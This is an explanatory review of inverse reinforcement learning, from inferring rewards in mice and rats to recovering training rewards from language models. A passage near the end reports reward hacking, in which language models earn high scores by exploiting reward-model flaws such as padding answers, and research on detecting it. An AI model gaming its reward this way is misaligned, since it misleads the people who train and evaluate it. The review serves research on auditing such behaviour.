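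The softmax equation implies that the average prediction error for an action equals log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability of taking it. If dopamine represents prediction error, it should therefore track how often a mouse makes each transition. Researchers can count transitions without any inverse method, so the counts provide another simple baseline. If they correlated with dopamine as well as the inferred rewards did, the inference would have added little. Experimenters could distinguish reward from prediction error directly by recording dopamine while giving mice water with and without warning.

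### Silencing neurons in rats

NeuRL, the earlier experiment with rats, linked inferred rewards to individual neurons. Each rat had to hold down a lever for 1.6 seconds until it felt a vibration on its paw, then release the lever within 0.6 seconds to earn sugar water. Kalweit and colleagues recorded about 30 neurons in each of two rats, in a part of the cortex that helps plan forelimb movements.

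They divided each trial into 0.2-second steps, with a choice between holding and releasing the lever at each step. They inferred the rewards that would make a softmax agent release the lever exactly as often as the rat did at each step. They then trained a neural network to predict these rewards from the activity of the neurons and the time since the trial began. For a new trial, the network converted neural activity into rewards, which gave the probability of releasing at each step.

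| Method | Correct release step, rat 1 | Correct release step, rat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| NeuRL | 36% | 44% |
| Neural network without rewards | 21% | 34% |
| Logistic regression | 15% | 33% |
| Random choice | 4% | 12% |

NeuRL was clearly more accurate, but this does not show that the neurons represent reward. The inferred reward is another way of describing when the rat tends to let go, so neurons that prepare the paw to move would also predict it. The two methods that map neural activity directly to actions were also at a disadvantage because they treated each time step separately, whereas NeuRL takes later steps into account. A decoder that combined several time steps without inferring rewards would be a fairer comparison.

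Kalweit and colleagues then compared the effects of silencing neurons in the model and in real rats. They identified ten neurons that send signals from the planning area to a neighbouring area that carries out movements. In the model, they set the activity of some of these neurons to zero. In four other rats, they used light to silence the same type of neuron on a quarter of the trials. Silencing the neurons during the period when the rat was supposed to release the lever slowed reactions in both the model and the real rats. Silencing them while the rat was still waiting for the vibration made no significant difference in either. The methods without rewards did not reproduce this pattern.

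This is a stronger test than a correlation, because the model had no data from silenced neurons. But the model matched only the direction of the effects, not their sizes. Kalweit and colleagues attribute the mismatch to having used different rats for the recordings and the silencing. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that these neurons help to trigger the release, so silencing them slows the rat regardless of what it wants.

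Members of the same group later worked on the memoryless switching method and PRISM, which focus on how goals change. Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on mice and on recordings of a human-controlled robot arm, without using neural data. Wu and colleagues returned to brain recordings but did not intervene in the brain.

Researchers could combine these approaches by inferring a mouse's current goal as it moves through the labyrinth and silencing candidate neurons at random moments. If the neurons maintain the goal of reaching water, silencing them should make the mouse abandon its trips to the port but not its trips home. If they help the mouse turn, silencing them should impair both kinds of trip.

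## Artificial agents: when rationality is unknown too

Most inverse methods assume that an agent chooses well by its own standards, apart from random errors and false beliefs. Suppose a simulated agent has two buttons and always presses the left one. If we know nothing about how well it chooses, we can't tell whether it prefers left and chooses well, prefers right and chooses badly, or presses left out of habit and has no preferences.

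*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies the general form of this problem. It describes an agent as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. The paper proves that any reward function can account for any policy if the observer is free to choose the planner, because one possible planner produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives.

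For every policy, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner-reward pairs that they call degenerate. For the button agent, these pairs are as follows.

| Planner | Reward for pressing left | Reward for pressing right |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |
| Presses left whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

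This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the inferred reward. Suppose a robot has to press a button on the agent's behalf, and each button is worth between −1 and 1 to the agent. The wrong choice can lose as much as 2 compared with the best button. If the robot knows nothing about the planner, its safest choice is to press a button at random, which can still lose 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, which says that whatever the robot does, some reward function compatible with the agent's behaviour makes the robot's loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

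New environments remove much of the ambiguity about an agent's reward when the observer can assume that the agent is optimal, but they don't help much when its rationality is also unknown. Suppose an experimenter puts food behind the left button in some rooms and behind the right one in others, and the agent always presses the button with food. This rules out a fixed habit of pressing left. But the agent may still like food and choose well, dislike food and choose badly, or have a separate habit for each room. In the experiment with the drifting cursor, a position gain of 1.91 would point to c = 1 if the person had planned well. A person with c = −1 would have a gain of 2.99 if they planned well, but could also have a gain of 1.91 if they planned badly. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so no further observation of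 its behaviour could help.

### Why simplicity does not help

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *description length*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so the program for any combination that fits the policy can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. A few extra instructions turn a program for the policy into any of the three degenerate combinations. For the third row of the table, the instructions amount to "ignore the reward and run this program". All three combinations are therefore close to the shortest possible.

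Goals describe behaviour compactly, but this does not rule out the planner that ignores rewards. In the mouse labyrinth, naming one of 64 dead ends takes only six bits, and a general route-finding method can then generate the turns. If this is the most compact description of the mouse's policy, the planner that ignores rewards can contain all of it. Predicting the mouse's turns in an unvisited branch could therefore show that its behaviour is organised around the water port, but not that the mouse wants to be there.

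The true combination of planner and reward function is probably longer than the degenerate ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete policy includes all of these choices but does not specify how much of each price is a mistake. The true planner and reward function do specify this, which takes extra information.

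Simplicity also does little to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. An observer can reverse the sign of every reward and add a planner that reverses it back, which takes only a few more instructions. Those instructions might still matter, because if each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But the difference in length depends on the programming language, and one with equally short commands for finding the highest and lowest values may favour neither version.

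### Assumptions, mechanisms and reports

People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. An inverse method could include such assumptions too.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only a limit on how much reward each agent loses by not acting optimally. The method observes several agents with the same reward function and keeps every candidate reward function under which each agent's loss is within its limit. Suppose that the rewards for the two buttons add up to 1 and neither is negative. If one agent always presses left and loses at most 0.2 by doing so, left must be worth at least 0.4. If a second agent always presses right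 and loses at most 0.1, left must be worth at most 0.55.

Adding more agents can only narrow this range. Kim and colleagues prove that imperfect agents can be enough to recover rewards under which the best behaviour is optimal, provided that the agents behave in sufficiently varied ways and the limits are tight. However, the range always includes a reward function that values every action equally, so the method needs a further rule to choose among the candidates. The limits also have to be correct. If the first agent values left at 0.1 and right at 0.9, it loses 0.8 by pressing left, and a limit of 0.2 excludes its true rewards. To set the limit, the observer has to know roughly how well the agent chooses, which is hard to judge without some idea of what it wants.

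Information about an agent's internal mechanism can help identify its goals when behaviour alone cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice holds a hand that loses to only one unlikely combination of cards. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell which by reading her code. In the first case, the program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%, while in the second it would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%.

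This works only if the observer knows what the variables in the program represent. A brain has no labelled variables, so neuroscientists would need what Pitkow calls a linking hypothesis. Even a fully understood mechanism leaves some ambiguity. Suppose the button agent stores a number for each button and presses the one with the lower number. Changing the numbers changes its choice, which rules out a fixed habit. But the numbers could be costs for an agent that chooses well or rewards for an agent that chooses badly. Calling them costs is sensible, but it assumes the agent is competent.

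People can also report what they want, but a report is behaviour too, and a planner that makes mistakes in choosing buttons could also make mistakes in describing preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions. They also cite a study in which some people changed their minds about which choice between gambles was rational after hearing an argument for the other choice. Reports and instructions are still useful if researchers can assume that people are reasonably honest and competent. In the cursor-balancing experiment, for example, the instructions were a good check on the inferred objectives because people had little reason to ignore them.

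### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers choose a model of how the agent makes decisions and hope that it is close enough. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors in this model are harmless under two standards. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stronger one also requires it to rank all other policies in the same order.

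| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always takes the best actions | None | None |
| The agent follows a softmax rule, valuing each action as if it would choose perfectly afterwards | Any error, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong temperature |
| The agent maximises reward plus entropy, as in the labyrinth studies | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

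To see the difference between the two standards, suppose an agent chooses among three actions worth 10, 2 and 0. It takes the best one 60% of the time, the second 30% and the worst 10%, however large the differences in value. An observer who assumes a softmax rule with a temperature of 1 will infer values of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. These values identify the best action correctly but get another preference wrong. The agent would rather alternate between the best and worst actions, for an average of 5, than always take the second, which is worth 2. Under the inferred values, alternating averages 0.90, which is less than the 1.10 for the second action.

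None of the three models is robust to errors in the assumed discount factor or dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) calculated how wrong such errors can make the inferred reward. Their distance measure is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. In the worst case, even a tiny error in the discount factor or the dynamics can make the distance between the inferred and true rewards at least 0.5.

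They explain this with an agent that can go to a destination directly or through a stopover. Suppose the direct route earns 1 and neither leg of the detour earns anything. The agent discounts by a factor of 0.94 per step, but the observer assumes 0.95. Now suppose the reward for the first leg of the detour rises by 190 and the reward for the second falls by 200. At a discount factor of 0.95 the two changes cancel, so the observer cannot tell the altered rewards from the true ones. At the agent's real discount factor, the changes add 190 − 188 = 2 to the value of the detour, which makes it better than the direct route.

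Any sensible researcher would reject a reward of 190 followed by a penalty of 200 as implausible. If the observer allowed only rewards between −10 and 10, the same kind of change could add at most 0.1 to the value of the detour. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their results are for the worst case and that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the problems. The results are therefore most worrying for methods that infer a separate reward for every state or action, as some of the mouse methods do. A cost function with two or three terms leaves less room for such errors, although in the trailer example a false assumption about the dynamics still changed an inferred weight threefold.

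Skalse and Abate also show that small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward. A softmax agent that presses left 50.5% of the time very slightly prefers left. If the recording shows 49.5%, the observer will infer the opposite preference. Such mistakes matter little if the agent really is almost indifferent, but more if someone then gives the inferred reward to a system that pursues it single-mindedly.

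### Networks with a known objective

Experimenters who train an artificial system know what reward they gave it, so they can check an inferred reward against it. Chalk and colleagues did this with small simulated neural networks, treating each neuron as an agent that decides whether to fire. All the neurons share one reward function, which depends on the network's pattern of activity and its input. Each neuron is also penalised for the information that its firing carries about the other neurons and the input.

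Chalk and colleagues optimised one network with eight neurons and a single input that had two possible values. The network earned a reward when exactly two neurons fired for one value or exactly six fired for the other. They then inferred the reward from the network's activity, without assuming anything about the reward's form. The inferred rewards fell into two clusters, and the rewarded patterns were the correct ones. The reward would have been hard to guess from the responses of individual neurons, which varied smoothly with the number of other neurons firing. They could also predict how the neurons would adapt if one died or if one input value became less common.

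The number of possible patterns doubles with every neuron, from 256 for eight neurons to about a trillion for 40, so inferring the reward for larger networks requires assumptions about its form. Chalk and colleagues tested three assumptions on a ring of 12 neurons that was rewarded when exactly four neighbours were active together. The first was that only a few patterns were rewarded, the second that the reward depended on single neurons and pairs, and the third that it depended only on the total number of active neurons. All three inferred rewards matched the true one reasonably well for the patterns that the network usually produced. But only the first two predicted how the network's activity would change when Chalk and colleagues increased the penalty on information.

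These tests used networks that Chalk and colleagues had optimised in the way their method assumes. For a network without input, the method gives a high reward to patterns in which each neuron's state is much more likely given the other neurons' states than it is on average. We could apply this formula to a network with random symmetrical connections and get a reward function, even though nobody had optimised the network for anything. With a real brain circuit, researchers would need to test, as Chalk and colleagues propose, whether the inferred reward predicts how the circuit adapts. They note that real networks may adapt only partially, and that the results could be misleading if a network is only approximately optimal.

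### Recovering rewards from language models

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They first train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues tried to recover such a reward from a trained model's behaviour. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, so they knew what it was.

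Joselowitz and colleagues then looked for a reward function, a weighted sum of features that the original language model computes from a text, that scored the trained model's non-toxic outputs above the original model's toxic ones. On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the inferred reward correctly classified 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. These figures partly reflect the design, because comparing non-toxic outputs with toxic ones gave the method examples of the distinction it was meant to recover. In a simpler test with short sentences, the inferred reward also separated toxic from non-toxic examples fairly well, but its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40.

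Joselowitz and colleagues also used the inferred rewards to train the original models again. The table shows how often the resulting models produced toxic text.

| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None with a toxicity reward | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| True reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Inferred reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Reward inferred from a badly trained model | 16.5% | 23.6% |

The result for the smaller model is encouraging, but matching the larger model's true reward was not a demanding test because that reward had so little effect. When the smaller model's original training had gone badly, the inferred reward was right only about half the time, no better than chance. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using such failures to detect bad training, but an auditor who did not know the true reward could not easily tell whether the training or the inference had failed.

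Many different rewards fitted about equally well. Eight versions of the reward fitted to the smaller model all classified sentences accurately, but some mainly punished toxic text and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. All eight came from one model that had received one reward, so their variety shows what the data left undetermined. Joselowitz and colleagues seem mistaken to see this variety as a strength on the grounds that it could represent the range of human preferences.

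Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this uncertainty in *The Alignment Auditor*. They estimate a probability distribution over the reward function's weights and update it over several rounds as they add more pairs of outputs. They report that the distribution narrows with each round, and that training with the average inferred reward reduces toxicity about as much as training with the true one.

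However, a narrower distribution is not good evidence that the ambiguity has gone. The method treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent, so the distribution can narrow even when the data cannot determine the weights. Suppose two features of a text, such as insults and swear words, always occur together. The data then determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight starts with an uncertainty of 1 and the pairs of outputs provide 100 times as much information as the initial assumptions, the uncertainty about each weight should still be about 0.7. Treating the weights as independent gives 0.1 instead, and this figure would keep shrinking with more data.

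In *Learning from Failures*, members of the same group (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) tried to make better use of the data by concentrating on pairs of outputs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They report that the resulting rewards work better for retraining than those from the standard method. These pairs should show most precisely where the inferred reward is wrong, but they may also include more outputs that the trained model produced by chance.

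Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, infer a reward by comparing the trained model's answers with the original model's answers to the same prompts. In their model of training, the reward for an answer is proportional to

log(probability after training / probability before training)

plus a constant for each prompt. If training raises the probability of a polite answer from 10% to 30% and lowers that of a rude one from 20% to 5%, the logarithms are 1.10 and −1.39, so the polite answer must have had the higher reward. To avoid computing the probabilities, Beigi and colleagues train a neural network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set of answers that otherwise come from the original model. The method for worms used a similar comparison with passive dynamics, but those researchers had to assume how a worm would drift, whereas Beigi and colleagues can run the original model.

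The inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher. Models trained on the inferred rewards also won close to half of their comparisons with the original trained models, as expected if the two behave alike. Beigi and colleagues then broke each reward into features to find *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model, for example by writing needlessly long answers. They used these features to detect reward hacking with more than 90% precision. But the search starts from known examples of hacking, so it may miss unknown kinds.

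The formula would assign a reward to any difference between two models. If an engineer edited a model to mention teapots in every answer, the formula would imply that the model had been rewarded for mentioning teapots. The formula also assumes that training continued until the model was optimal. If training stopped early, behaviour that the model learns slowly would seem less rewarding than it was.

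### The training reward and the trained system's goal

All these studies compare the inferred reward with the reward used in training, but a trained system may not pursue that reward. Suppose an experimenter trains the button agent with food that is always behind the left button. The agent could learn to look for food or to press left, and it would earn the maximum reward either way. An inverse method that inferred a reward for food would match the training reward perfectly, but if the agent had learned to press left, the method would wrongly predict what the agent does when the food moves.

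The training reward explains why the behaviour exists, but the trained system may not pursue that reward, just as evolution or learning could have favoured low-effort movements without the brain calculating effort. A better test would put the system in situations where the training reward and other possible goals would lead to different actions. Beigi and colleagues accept part of this point, since they aim to recover only an objective that explains how training changed the model's behaviour, not the exact training reward. Even in new situations, the observer must assume something about the agent's competence, because an agent that presses left after the food has moved may still want food but not have noticed the change.

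### Using the brain's objectives in AI

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap, considers inferring the brain's objectives and building them into AI systems. Objectives are attractive because, unlike the details of a neural circuit, they do not depend on the hardware. The roadmap evaluates three approaches: looking for objectives that lead artificial networks to develop brain-like representations, inferring rewards from the brain's reward systems, and cataloguing objectives that evolved long ago.

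The first approach has the problem Chalk and colleagues found in their ring of neurons, where several reward functions fitted normal activity but not all predicted how it would change. The second requires researchers to distinguish rewards from other signals, and dopamine may represent reward prediction errors rather than rewards. As for the third, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's goals differ from evolution's.

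An AI system would also combine the inferred reward with a planner unlike a person's. Two reward functions that predict the same human behaviour can lead to very different actions in a system that plans further ahead or has options that people lack. Engineers would need to test an inferred objective in conditions very different from those in which it was inferred before building it into such a system. They would also have to decide which of the observed human choices were mistakes, and they could not determine this from brain recordings alone.
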